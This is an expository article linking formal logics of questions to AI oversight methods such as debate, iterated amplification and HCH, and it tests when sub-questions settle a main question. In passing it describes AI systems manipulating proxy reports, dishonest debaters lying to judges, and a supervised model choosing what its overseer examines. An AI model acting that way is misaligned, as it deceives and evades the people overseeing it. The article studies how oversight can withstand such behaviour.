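# Formal logics of questions and the oversight of AI by breaking questions into sub-questions

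## What is oversight by decomposition, and what is a logic of questions?

Oversight by decomposition is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. The overseer starts with the main question she wants answered. Someone splits it into sub-questions that a person can judge, and a rule combines the answers into an answer to the main question. The sub-questions and the rule together make up a decomposition. The logic of questions, or erotetic logic (from the Greek for asking), is older and developed separately. Since the mid-twentieth century, logicians have tried to say what a question is and what counts as answering it, and more recently, when one question validly leads to another. Anyone who relies on a decomposition wants to know whether the sub-questions settle the main question, and that looks like a problem for this kind of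 logic to address.

### Judging an answer one could not have found

Developers training a machine-learning system need some way of telling good outputs from bad ones. The rules provide this in Go, and a person can provide it for labelling photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) discuss tasks that are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to judge whether an AI has done them well.

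Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI could imitate human opinions about the designs, but those opinions may be far from the best. Waiting to see how the built network performs would work in principle, but each data point takes about ten years. The remaining option is to use a proxy, such as passengers' reported satisfaction. This is easy to measure, but a system that optimises hard enough for it may learn to manipulate the reports.

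*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the difficulty as a series of levels. At the easiest level, a person can demonstrate the task. At the next, she cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot's backflip. At a harder level, the answer has a flaw too subtle for her to notice. A second AI could point the flaw out, but she then has to judge whether it is real, and the criticism may also be flawed.

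### Four ways to split the work

Factored cognition means solving a problem through many small tasks, where each worker sees only a part of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, an introduction by the research non-profit Ought, begins with the questions a person could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. An obscure question about supersymmetry is probably not among them, because learning the physics would take too long. Suppose the person has 100 equally capable assistants, each with 15 minutes of their own to think, but so fast that their replies arrive immediately. If each assistant also has 100 such assistants, the person has 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought in total, though nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. The project's open question is which problems would still be out of reach.

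HCH, an idea of Paul Christiano's, takes the thought experiment to its limit. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers any sub-question exactly as that person would if she had the machine. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan using the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One copy of the holidaymaker looks up flight prices, another compares climates, a third checks travel restrictions, and the original reads their replies and picks a destination. The reason to hope that HCH gives trustworthy answers is that it consists entirely of people who are trying to give good ones.

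Nobody can employ endless copies of one person, so iterated amplification trains a model to stand in for them. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a human expert H receives a question and asks a useful sub-question, which the current model X answers. H then asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the main question. The developers train X to predict the answers that H and X reach together, then repeat the process with the improved X. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. Once X has learned to answer easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into easy ones. X then learns those answers too, and the process continues with harder questions. For the transport designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Further copies of X would split the cost question into construction,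 maintenance and disruption to the city. H still has to weigh cost against usefulness, and the developers hope X will learn that value judgment along with the facts.

The same paper's experiments used much tidier problems. In one, X had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle. A question about 20 shuffles can be split into asking where 10 shuffles send the item and then where 10 more send it from there. X learned such tasks well. But a fixed algorithm, not H, chose the sub-questions, so the result gives no evidence on whether people can split messy problems like the transport one, as the paper acknowledges.

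In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Both see the question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. In the example from Irving and colleagues, the question is again where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because Bali had already beaten her first answer.

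According to Christiano and colleagues, the two training methods differ mainly in who answers the sub-questions. In amplification, independent copies of the model answer them, while in debate the answers come from one of the two contestants, who has a position to defend. The judge in a debate also sees far less of the argument. In her conversation with Filan, Barnes describes a debater who has a whole tree of claims in mind, while her opponent works down the tree looking for a flawed leaf. If a strong opponent picks the worst leaf he can find and the judge sees nothing wrong with it, that is evidence for the entire tree, but it is no evidence if the opponent is lazy or incompetent. A single transcript therefore proves little, and debate is meant to reward honest answers over a long course of training. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

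### What a quick judge can decide

The best-known theoretical result about debate comes from the 2018 paper and borrows from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem demands. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. On its own, H can decide only the problems that such an algorithm can solve directly. If one helper may hand it evidence to check, H can decide the problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. With two opponents, Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, at the end of which H rules for her:

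∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, and the x's are the statements that Alice and Bob make in turn. If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, this pattern covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. So a polynomial-time judge, who has time only for short, simple checks, can correctly decide any PSPACE problem, including those far too long for her to work through alone, provided that both debaters play optimally.

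For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2⁶⁴, a range of some 18 billion billion numbers. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after 64 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime. She only has to add, subtract and check one number, and if Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

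The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of optimal play. Alice has to know the correct count before the debate begins, and there is no limit on the computing power she may use to find it. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, to suggest that supervision need not be the bottleneck. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses the problem of unlimited computation. In the original framework, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Under the new protocols, an honest debater can succeed with polynomially many, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. This is an improvement because an overseer has little use for a guarantee about debaters that nobody could build.

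### What these methods assume

All four ways of splitting a question depend on the sub-answers settling the main question. When counting prime numbers, arithmetic guarantees this, because if both halves of the count are right, the total is right. The transport planner has no such guarantee. She could get a correct answer to every question on her list and still choose the worse design, because the list left out something important or because she weighed the items badly. Christiano and colleagues require only that the sub-answers help at all, since any improvement over a single copy of X gives X something to learn from. That may be enough to keep training going, but it is not enough for someone who has to decide now whether to believe the final answer.

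Somebody must also be able to answer the sub-questions. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never gets to see the coin. In a less obvious case that Barnes raised with Filan, a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout its training data, and a judge has no evident way to check this without going through the data herself. Even when the judge can answer a question, she may get it wrong. *AI safety via debate* discusses belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and raises the question of what an honest debater could do against an opponent who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. Another problem is obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that some step is false but neither can find it.

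The methods also differ in who picks the sub-questions. In HCH a well-meaning person picks them, and in the early stages of amplification H does. But Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated X could eventually take over finding useful sub-questions, and the system under supervision would then be choosing what its supervisor looks at. In debate, the debaters make this choice from the start. Debate can tolerate a dishonest debater only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is Irving and colleagues' central claim about the debate game. They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Debate therefore replaces the assumption that nobody cheats with the assumption that an opponent will catch the cheating and be able to convince the judge of it.

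### A question as a set of possible answers

Most logicians model a question by its possible answers. The central notion is the direct answer, which is one of the statements the questioner wants someone to choose from. It need not be true, but it must give exactly as much information as she requested. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, whose 1976 book did much to fix the vocabulary, wrote that a direct answer "completely, but just completely, answers the question" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry).

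A traveller who cannot find her passport asks, "Is it at home, at the office or at the embassy?" Her question has three direct answers, one for each place. "It is at home or at the office" is a partial answer, because it narrows the choice without completing it. *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* (Whitcomb and Millson, 2024) defines a partial answer as one that joins some but not all of the direct answers with "or". A presupposition is a statement that follows from every direct answer. Each of the three answers implies that the passport exists and that it is in one of the three places, so the question presupposes both.

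A question is sound if at least one of its direct answers is true. The traveller's question is sound if her passport is at the embassy, but unsound if she left it in a taxi, because then all three direct answers are false. In that case the useful reply is a corrective answer, which denies a presupposition of the question, such as "It isn't in any of those places." A question is safe if it is sound whatever the facts are, and risky otherwise. Hers is risky because the passport might be in a taxi. She could have asked a safe question, "Is it at home or not?", provided that "not" covers every other possibility, including that the passport no longer exists.

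That proviso matters because a yes-or-no question can lack a true direct answer. Whitcomb and Millson use an old example from philosophy, "Is the present king of France bald?" If "no" means that there is such a king and he has hair, then both direct answers are false. Soundness can also depend on what one already takes as given. In their terms, the question is "sound relative to" the statement that France has a king. An overseer who has already accepted a false statement may therefore face a sub-question that looks sound to her but has no true answer.

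This model easily fits some of the questions overseers ask, such as "Which of these two designs is better?" It fits "What could go wrong with this design?" less well, because nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Logicians dispute whether every question has a definite set of direct answers, and they also disagree about what counts as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking who was President of the United States in 1978. Most theorists accept "Jimmy Carter was" and reject "someone over three inches tall was", but at least one account counts the second as a correct answer too. An overseer should side with the majority, because otherwise an AI could answer her questions truthfully without telling her anything useful.

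### Three traditions

Partition semantics, which Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed in 1984, treats a question as a division of all possible states of the world into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete answer. Inferential erotetic logic (IEL), which Andrzej Wiśniewski has developed since the 1990s, allows any set of two or more statements to serve as the direct answers to a question, and studies inferences whose conclusions are questions. Inquisitive semantics, as Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen present it in *Inquisitive Semantics* (2013), uses one notion of meaning for both statements and questions. It identifies a question with all the pieces of information that would resolve it.

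The differences show up in ordinary questions. "If the passport comes by Friday, will she catch the flight?" has two natural answers, "if it comes, she will" and "if it comes, she won't". On the logician's usual reading of "if", both are true when the passport does not come, so the answers overlap and cannot be cells of a partition. Such overlaps were one motive for inquisitive semantics.

The frameworks also differ in how they treat soundness. The cells of a partition together cover every possibility, and so do the resolving pieces of information in the basic inquisitive system. Some answer is therefore always true, so every question in these two frameworks is safe by construction. To represent the traveller's question as a partition, one must either add a fourth cell for "somewhere else" or leave out the worlds with the taxi in them. IEL can represent her question as it stands, with three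 answers and the risk that none of them is true. This is an advantage of IEL for finding hidden assumptions in a list of sub-questions, although Whitcomb and Millson note that a rough translation exists between IEL and the partition view whenever the direct answers form a partition.

### How far the two literatures have met

Little work connects oversight by decomposition with logics of questions. As of December 2026, no published guarantee for an oversight method appears to derive from a logic of questions. The existing guarantees come from complexity theory. The newest is in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a debate protocol for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions, meaning roughly that small chances of error in the sub-answers rarely change the conclusion. The paper also proves that no protocol for this class of problems can do better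 if it uses human judgments only as a black box. Stability limits how errors spread, but it doesn't address what a sub-question presupposes or whether it has a true answer.

People who work on question decomposition in language models seem largely unaware that a logic of questions exists. Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, write that the practice "currently lacks a rigorous mathematical foundation". They cite work on topics from algebraic topology to prompting techniques, but none on the logic of questions. The foundation they propose uses operads, which are algebraic structures for operations with several inputs and one output. Here the operations are questions with blanks. For example, "How long did the *Titanic* take to sink after it hit the iceberg?" can be broken into "When did it hit the iceberg?", "When did it sink?" and "How long is it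 from ___ to ___?", with the first two answers filling the blanks. The decomposition is legitimate if plugging the first two questions into the third gives back the original.

This works well for factual questions that chain together. It seems less promising for the transport designs, because putting the comparisons of cost and usefulness into "Given ___ and ___, which design is better?" produces a narrower question than the planner's own. The test also doesn't check whether the sub-questions are sound.

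A few authors have done related work between the two fields. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, draws on a theory of reasoning in which a judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" when further questions would not overturn it. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes a chatbot based on this theory that leads its user through a graph of questions in a Socratic style. Both aim to improve the user's judgment rather than to check an AI's answers. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue that researchers should study dialogues of joint inquiry where they have traditionally studied persuasion, and they look to formal models of argument for help. A forum post, *Can questions rigidly designate intentions*, explicitly applies partition semantics to alignment. It suggests inferring a system's goals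 from the questions it puts to its surroundings. For instance, an animal that eats only red things might be asking "Is this food?" or "Is this red?" The post presents the application to AI as speculation and reports no result.

The lack of contact is odd, because Wiśniewski's logic already contains an idea very like the one behind factored cognition. *An Essay on Inferential Erotetic Logic* states the principle that a problem should be broken into simpler ones whose solutions can be combined into a solution of the whole. Wiśniewski separates static decomposition, where someone fixes a set of independent sub-questions in advance, from dynamic decomposition, where the next sub-question depends on the answers so far. A planner who lists all her transport questions before anyone starts work is decomposing statically. Amplification is dynamic, because H sees each sub-answer before choosing the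 next sub-question. For the dynamic case, Wiśniewski requires that resolving the sub-questions also resolves the main question. This is the first assumption of the oversight methods, and at least for questions in a formal language, one could try to prove that it holds. His basic tool for dynamic decomposition is the search scenario, a tree that gives the next sub-question to ask after each possible answer, until the main question is answered. A sub-question may enter the tree only by erotetic implication, a relation that holds when one question, perhaps together with some premises, licenses asking another.

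## When does one question validly lead to another?

People often move from one question to another without a theory of how they do it. Wiśniewski's essay on inferential erotetic logic, in Cordes's *Asking and Answering* (2021), gives an example. Someone wants to know where Andrew has gone. She believes that he went to London if he took his umbrella, and to Paris or Moscow if he didn't, so she asks whether he took it. As a preliminary test of such inferences, Wiśniewski suggests putting "so the question arises" before the last question and checking whether the result is undoubtedly true. He admits that some cases remain unclear because the intuitive idea of validity is fuzzy, so his logic uses a definition instead. He acknowledges that the choice of definition is partly arbitrary, but thinks the same is true of logics of ordinary inference, where people have got used to the older choices.

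### Two conditions

A valid inference from a main question to a sub-question must meet two conditions, and it may use premises the asker already accepts. The soundness condition is that if the main question has a true direct answer and the premises are true, the sub-question also has a true direct answer. The narrowing condition is that every direct answer to the sub-question, together with the premises, implies that some smaller group of the main question's direct answers contains a true one. Wiśniewski calls the narrowing condition "open-minded cognitive usefulness". It covers every answer to the sub-question because the asker doesn't know which one she will get.

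Wiśniewski states the conditions exactly using multiple-conclusion entailment. Ordinary entailment relates a set of statements to a single statement. Multiple-conclusion entailment, written ⊫, relates a set of statements X to a set of statements Y, and holds if at least one statement in Y is true whenever every statement in X is true. "Andrew went to Paris or Moscow" entails neither "Andrew went to Paris" nor "Andrew went to Moscow", but it multiple-conclusion-entails the set containing both. For finite sets in classical logic, this is equivalent to entailing the members of Y joined by "or". The equivalence can fail when Y is infinite, and it fails in some non-classical logics (Wiśniewski 2017, *Generalized Entailments*).

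Wiśniewski introduced the resulting relation between questions in *Erotetic implications* (1994). Let dQ be the set of direct answers to a question Q. Then Q erotetically implies Q₁ on the basis of a set of premises X if and only if:

(soundness) for each A in dQ, X ∪ {A} ⊫ dQ₁

(narrowing) for each B in dQ₁, there is a non-empty proper subset Y of dQ such that X ∪ {B} ⊫ Y

A proper subset of a set lacks at least one of its members.

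His standard example has the main question "Who let the cat in: Andrew, Dorothy or Paul?" and the sub-question "Is the cat black, or is it grey?" The premises are that Andrew let the cat in if and only if it is black, and that Dorothy or Paul let it in if and only if it is grey. Soundness holds because the cat is black if Andrew let it in and grey if Dorothy or Paul did, so a true answer to the main question guarantees a true answer to the sub-question. This isn't trivial, because a cat could be neither black nor grey. Narrowing holds because each colour rules out at least one person. If the cat is black, the true answer to the main question lies in {Andrew}, and if it is grey, the true answer lies in {Dorothy, Paul}.

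The conditions also connect the two questions in reverse. If the cat is ginger and the premises are true, then none of the three people let it in. In general, if the premises are true, the main question and the implied sub-question are either both sound or both unsound (Wiśniewski, 2012, *Varieties of Erotetic Implication*).

Ruling out an answer doesn't always narrow a question. Suppose the traveller from earlier, who asks whether her passport is at home, at the office or at the embassy, goes on to ask, "Is it at home?" A "no" rules out one of her three answers but doesn't guarantee that either of the others is true, because she may have left the passport in a taxi. The inference from the first question to the second is invalid until she adds the premise that the passport is in one of the three places, an assumption she might not have noticed.

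Conversely, learning something can narrow the main question without ruling out any of its direct answers. Suppose that Alice has a key if the door is locked, and that Bob or Carol has one if it isn't. Learning that the door is unlocked narrows "Who has a key: Alice, Bob or Carol?" to Bob and Carol, because at least one of them must have a key. It doesn't rule out Alice, who may have one as well. Wiśniewski shows that narrowing and ruling out coincide if the premises guarantee that the main question is sound and its direct answers exclude one another.

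### Stricter versions, and questions that arise from statements

In the cat example, "grey" is only a partial answer. Erotetic implication is regular if every answer to the sub-question, together with the premises, entails a single direct answer to the main question. *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios* (Wiśniewski, 2017) gives the example of someone who asks who discovered polonium and knows that the same person discovered radium. Her question regularly implies "Who discovered radium?", since any name that answers the radium question also answers hers.

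Strong erotetic implication rules out some irrelevant sub-questions that the basic definition allows. Suppose the traveller already knows that her passport is at home or at the office. This knowledge alone narrows her three-way question, so it still does so when combined with either answer to "Is the moon full?" Her question therefore implies the one about the moon under the basic definition. The strong version requires each sub-answer, together with the premises, to narrow the original question in some way that the premises alone don't.

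Whitcomb and Millson point out that even an implication that is both strong and regular can bring in irrelevant material. If someone knows that the *Republic* has an author and that the phone book has a 104th digit, but not who the author is or what the digit is, then "Who wrote the *Republic*?" implies, in this strict sense, "Who wrote the *Republic* and what is the 104th digit in the phone book?" They remove most such cases by requiring a sub-question to be minimal, meaning that making any of its answers logically weaker would break the implication, but they concede that some cases remain.

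Other questions arise from statements alone. A set of statements X evokes a question Q if X guarantees that Q has a true direct answer but doesn't entail any particular one:

X ⊫ dQ, and X entails no A in dQ

"There is a cat in this room" and "Someone let it in" together evoke "Who let the cat in?" In an example from Whitcomb and Millson, "Fiona is smiling" evokes "Is Fiona happy?" It doesn't evoke "Is Fiona smiling?", which it already answers, or "Is the present king of France smiling?", which may have no true answer.

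Evocation fits some natural cases badly. In classical logic, contradictory statements entail everything, including every direct answer to every question, so they evoke nothing. Yet a judge who has just heard two debaters contradict each other has obvious questions. Wiśniewski acknowledges the problem in his essay and points to several ways to repair the definition. In another chapter of the same volume, David Hitchcock recalls his earlier study of 17 arguments for questions that he had found on the web. Five of them had a premise that seemed relevant but did not help satisfy the conditions for evocation. In all five, the writer was asking why something was so, and the premise showed that it was unexpected.

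### When the sub-answers settle the main question

Partition semantics has a simpler relation between questions. According to Groenendijk and Stokhof, one question entails another if every proposition that completely answers the first also completely answers the second. "On which day, if any, will the passport arrive?" entails "Will it arrive by Friday?", because anyone who knows the day knows whether it is by Friday. In terms of partitions, every cell of the question about the day lies inside a cell of the question about Friday. Similarly, several questions together entail another if every proposition that completely answers all of them also completely answers that one.

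Inquisitive semantics defines entailment through a relation called support. An information state is the set of possible worlds that the available information leaves open. In the basic propositional system, a state supports a simple statement if the statement is true in every world in the state. It supports the question whether p or q if it supports p or supports q. For example, a state might contain two worlds, one where only p is true and one where only q is true. The statement "p or q" is true in both worlds, but the state supports neither p nor q, so it doesn't support the question. A person in this state knows that the question has a true answer but not which answer is true.

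A set of premises then entails a conclusion if every state that supports all the premises also supports the conclusion. Both premises and conclusions can be statements or questions. Statements entail a question when they resolve it, and questions entail a further question when resolving them all also resolves the further one. In *Inquisitive Logic*, Ciardelli (2022) can therefore treat both answerhood and the dependence of one question on others as forms of entailment.

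For the basic system, Ciardelli also proved an equivalent test that is easier to apply to a list of sub-questions. The sub-questions entail the main question exactly when every combination of answers to them entails some answer to the main question in classical logic. In an example from Whitcomb and Millson, a student, James, may visit his teacher's office hours if and only if he is vaccinated or has an exemption. Given this rule, "Is he vaccinated?" and "Is he exempt?" jointly entail "Is he allowed to visit?" Of the four possible pairs of answers, three mean that he is allowed and the fourth means that he isn't. Neither sub-question is enough alone, because a "no" to either wouldn't settle whether he is allowed to visit.

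Wiśniewski arrived at the same relation from inferential erotetic logic. In *Generalized Entailments* he defines "constructive generalized entailment" between sets of answers and proves that it coincides with inquisitive entailment in the basic propositional system. "Constructive" means that the sub-answers must pick out a particular answer to the main question, not just guarantee that one of its answers is true. He warns that the result depends on being able to list the resolutions of every question, which some inquisitive logics don't allow.

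Erotetic implication leads from the main question to a sub-question, whereas question entailment leads from the sub-questions back to the main question. If a main question regularly implies a sub-question without any premises, the narrowing condition means that the sub-question entails the main question. For example, "Will the passport arrive by Friday?" erotetically implies "On which day, if any, will it arrive?", and the second question entails the first. Erotetic implication can also hold without this reverse entailment. The question about the day erotetically implies the question about Friday, because "yes" and "no" each narrow down the day, but the question about Friday does not entail the question about the day, because a "yes" does not settle the exact day.

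Wiśniewski compares his definition with two earlier proposals. Belnap called a question true if it had a true direct answer, and defined entailment between questions as the preservation of truth. This gives the soundness condition without the narrowing condition. Groenendijk and Stokhof's entailment resembles narrowing, but does not allow partial answers or statements as premises. It also has no counterpart to the soundness condition, which would be trivially satisfied in their framework because every question there is safe. Inquisitive semantics has a further relation, compliance, for responding to a question with another question. Łupkowski (2015), in *Question Dependency in Terms of Compliance and Erotetic Implication*, shows that compliance is narrower and stricter than erotetic implication.

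### Checking an argument with two steps

An overseer often has to judge an argument that is correct only if all its steps are. Suppose an AI's argument has two steps, A and B, and her main question is "Are A and B both right?" This question does not erotetically imply the obvious sub-question, "Is A right?" The soundness condition holds, assuming that A is either right or not. But the narrowing condition fails, because it has to hold for every answer to the sub-question and here it holds only for "no". If A is wrong, the answer to the main question is "no", but if A is right, the answer depends on B and could still be "yes" or "no".

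The difficulty affects every yes-or-no main question. Such a question has only two direct answers, so narrowing it means settling it. It can therefore imply a sub-question only if every answer to that sub-question, given the premises, settles the main question. This severely limits the sub-questions available to someone whose main question is "Is this argument correct?"

Wiśniewski's slides on search scenarios include an inference of the same form, from "Is Andrew silly and ugly?" to "Is Andrew ugly?", among their examples of inferences from questions to questions. The slides don't mark it as valid or invalid. It is invalid by the definition they give later, but it arguably passes Wiśniewski's informal test, since it sounds natural to say that the question arises whether Andrew is ugly.

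A valid route does exist, but it needs another question in between. This is the four-way question of whether both steps are right, only A is, only B is, or neither is:

?(A ∧ B) ⟶ ?{A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B, ¬A ∧ B, ¬A ∧ ¬B} ⟶ ?A

Let A mean that one step is right and B that another is, and write ?A for the question whether A or not-A. The question ?(A ∧ B) erotetically implies the four-way question of which steps are right, because each answer to the four-way question settles whether both are. The four-way question in turn implies ?A, because the answer A narrows the four cases to two and the answer not-A narrows them to the other two. But ?(A ∧ B) does not directly imply ?A, so erotetic implication is not transitive.

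Wiśniewski uses the same device for "or". In one of his search scenarios, Andrew left for London if and only if he flew by BA or Ryanair. "Did Andrew leave for London?" doesn't imply "Did Andrew fly by BA?", because if the answer to the second question is "no", he might still have flown by Ryanair. So the scenario includes a question between them, "Did Andrew fly by BA, or by Ryanair, or by neither of them?" Wiśniewski describes such questions as indispensable, but adds that they "are not supposed to be asked and answered". For an argument with 20 steps, the overseer therefore doesn't have to answer the corresponding question, which would have more than a million answers. It is there only to justify the simple questions that she does ask.

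Whether one question implies another also depends on what she already knows. Once she has established that B is right, she can add this to her premises. The main question then directly implies "Is A right?", because either answer would settle the main question. In a 20-step argument, only the last check is directly justified in this way. If the first 19 answers are all "yes", the main question is still logically open.

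Most people would say she had made progress. If each of the twenty steps independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 36 per cent chance of being right at the start and a 60 per cent chance after ten steps have passed. The narrowing condition doesn't reflect this change, because it is about what the answers guarantee. Whitcomb and Millson mention that probabilistic relations might usefully replace entailment in this logic, but they don't work the idea out. This extension would be valuable to overseers, who rarely get guarantees.

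### Valid steps to an irrelevant question

Adding an intermediate question, which makes it possible to reach "Is A right?" by valid steps, can also make it possible to reach questions that nobody should ask. In Whitcomb and Millson's example, someone wonders whether it is raining. Her question erotetically implies "What are all the facts?", since a complete list of the facts would include the weather. That question in turn implies "Is the number of grains of sand even?", because either answer would exclude many of the possible lists. Whitcomb and Millson conclude that anyone who felt bound to take up every implied question would have to either stop wondering about anything or pursue endless trivia.

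A simpler intermediate question also works, such as "Is it raining, and is the number of grains of sand even?" It has four answers, and the route through it has the same form as the route from "Are A and B both right?" to "Is A right?" A chain of this kind can join any two safe yes-or-no questions, so the validity of every step is no evidence that the last question is relevant to the first. The question about A is worth asking because its answer, together with an answer about B, settles the main question. Knowing whether the number of grains of sand is even does not help settle whether it is raining.

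One possible remedy is to allow only strong regular implication, which Whitcomb and Millson prove to be transitive. In outline, if every answer to one question entails an answer to a second, and every answer to the second entails an answer to a third, then every answer to the first entails an answer to the third. This remedy would rule out the question about sand. But it would also rule out "Is A right?", which narrows the four-way question without settling it, and so the overseer would lose the most natural way of checking an argument.

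### Does the narrowing condition ask too much?

Another remedy is to weaken the narrowing condition so that the overseer can go straight to "Is A right?" Wiśniewski considers two ways to do this. The existential version requires only that some answer to the sub-question narrows the main question. The other version, eliminative erotetic implication, keeps the soundness condition and requires that some answer to the sub-question rules out a direct answer to the main question. "Are A and B both right?" implies "Is A right?" in both senses, because "A is wrong" rules out "yes" and leaves only "no".

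He rejects the existential version as too general to capture which inferences are intuitively valid. Suppose someone who wants to know whether a bridge is safe asks, "Has it already collapsed?" A "yes" would settle the matter, but she should expect a "no", and she would learn almost nothing from it. Both weaker versions allow this question, so a list of sub-questions could meet either standard even if every likely answer was useless.

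Still, debate seems to depend on something like the weaker relation. A debater attacks a step because he expects the judge to find it wrong, which would defeat the whole argument. If she finds the step right, her finding doesn't logically narrow the question of whether the argument is correct. It is at most evidence of the kind Barnes described.

In his 2021 essay, Wiśniewski returns to the objection that only some answers to a sub-question should have to be useful. Citing work by Paweł Łupkowski, Jonathan Ginzburg and others, he replies that experiments and studies of dialogue corpora have found that people quite often move to auxiliary questions that are useful whatever the answer. He gives no figures, but concludes that inferences meeting the strict standard are not artefacts of the theory. This is a good answer to the claim that people never reason this way, but it doesn't show that it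 is a mistake to ask a question when only one of its answers would be useful.

Hitchcock's evidence suggests that logical relations are only part of what makes a question worth asking. He collected 200 arguments for questions from the web, mostly on controversial topics, and classified them by his own judgment. Half of those that argued for a non-rhetorical question appealed to a need to answer it. Only 20 of the 200 argued for a question by asserting one of its presuppositions, though this doesn't directly test the narrowing condition, because people may not mention what they take to be obvious. The results suggest that an overseer's reasons for choosing a sub-question will often be practical ones that neither evocation nor erotetic implication represents.

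### Three tests for a decomposition

These relations provide three separate tests for a decomposition. It is jointly sufficient if every combination of answers to the sub-questions, with the premises, entails an answer to the main question. This is question entailment. It has step-by-step usefulness if each sub-question, at the point where someone asks it, narrows the main question whatever the answer turns out to be. It preserves soundness if each sub-question has a true direct answer whenever the main question does and the premises are true. A decomposition can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two:

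| Main question | Sub-questions | Joint sufficiency | Step-by-step usefulness | Preserved soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are A and B both right? | Is A right? Is B right? | Pass | Fail: "A is right" narrows nothing | Pass |
| Who let the cat in: Andrew, Dorothy or Paul? | Is the cat black, or is it grey? | Fail: "grey" leaves Dorothy and Paul | Pass | Pass |
| Is the passport at home? | Is it in her bedroom or in her kitchen? | Pass | Pass | Fail: it may be in a taxi |

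The passport example is the most troubling for oversight. Both answers to the sub-question imply "yes" to the main question, because her bedroom and her kitchen are both at home. If the passport is in a taxi, the true answer to the main question is "no", and the sub-question has no true answer. Someone who still chooses between the bedroom and the kitchen will reach the wrong conclusion, even though the inference is valid.

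The failure in the two-step argument matters less if the overseer is going to get answers to a fixed list of sub-questions, because she can then do without step-by-step usefulness. Wiśniewski's relation for this static case, reducibility, doesn't include it. As he defines it in *Generalized Entailments*, a question is reducible to a set of questions if the set is jointly sufficient, soundness carries over to each member, and no member has more direct answers than the original. "Are A and B both right?" is therefore reducible to "Is A right?" and "Is B right?", although it erotetically implies neither. Step-by-step usefulness matters more if the overseer chooses each sub-question based on the last answer, or may have to stop before finishing the list.

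None of the three tests measures difficulty. Every question entails itself and erotetically implies itself, so an overseer could "split" her main question into a single copy of itself and pass all three.

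## Can a hard question always be broken into simple ones?

In one sense, a hard question can nearly always be broken into simple ones. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, proved that a very wide class of questions reduces to yes-or-no questions. But these are simple only in form, and one can be just as hard to answer as the question it replaces. The results also depend on whether the decomposition is static, with a fixed list of sub-questions, or dynamic, with each sub-question depending on earlier answers.

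### Fixed lists of sub-questions

Reducibility, which the previous section described in words, is the relation for static decomposition. Formally, a question Q is reducible to a non-empty set of questions Φ if and only if:

(soundness) for each A in dQ and each question Qᵢ in Φ, A ⊫ dQᵢ

(efficacy) every set that contains exactly one direct answer to each question in Φ, and nothing else, entails some direct answer to Q

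(relative simplicity) no question in Φ has more direct answers than Q

The second clause means that soundness also carries over from the sub-questions to the main question, because true answers to all the sub-questions together entail an answer to the main question, which must then be true. The definition also prevents a sub-question from presupposing anything that the main question doesn't, so the traveller cannot reduce "Is my passport at home?" to "Is it in my bedroom or in my kitchen?" Unlike erotetic implications, reductions can be chained. If each sub-question reduces to a further list, the main question reduces to all of those lists combined.

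A simple yes-no question has two direct answers, a statement and its negation. One of them is always true in classical logic, so every such question is safe. The 2001 paper builds on Wiśniewski's earlier theorem that a question is safe if and only if it reduces to some set of simple yes-no questions that it erotetically implies. The "if" half is easy to see, because a question that reduces to sub-questions that always have true answers must always have a true answer too.

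A risky question therefore has no such reduction. The traveller with the missing passport could ask about each of her three places separately and hear "no" three times. To get a reduction, she must either add "none of these" as a fourth answer or accept the premise that the passport is in one of the three places.

To allow for such premises, Leśniewski and Wiśniewski define reducibility on the basis of a set of premises X. An answer to the main question may then follow from the sub-answers together with X, provided that X alone doesn't entail it. With the premise, the traveller needs only two sub-questions, "Is it at home?" and "Is it at the office?", because two "no" answers leave only the embassy.

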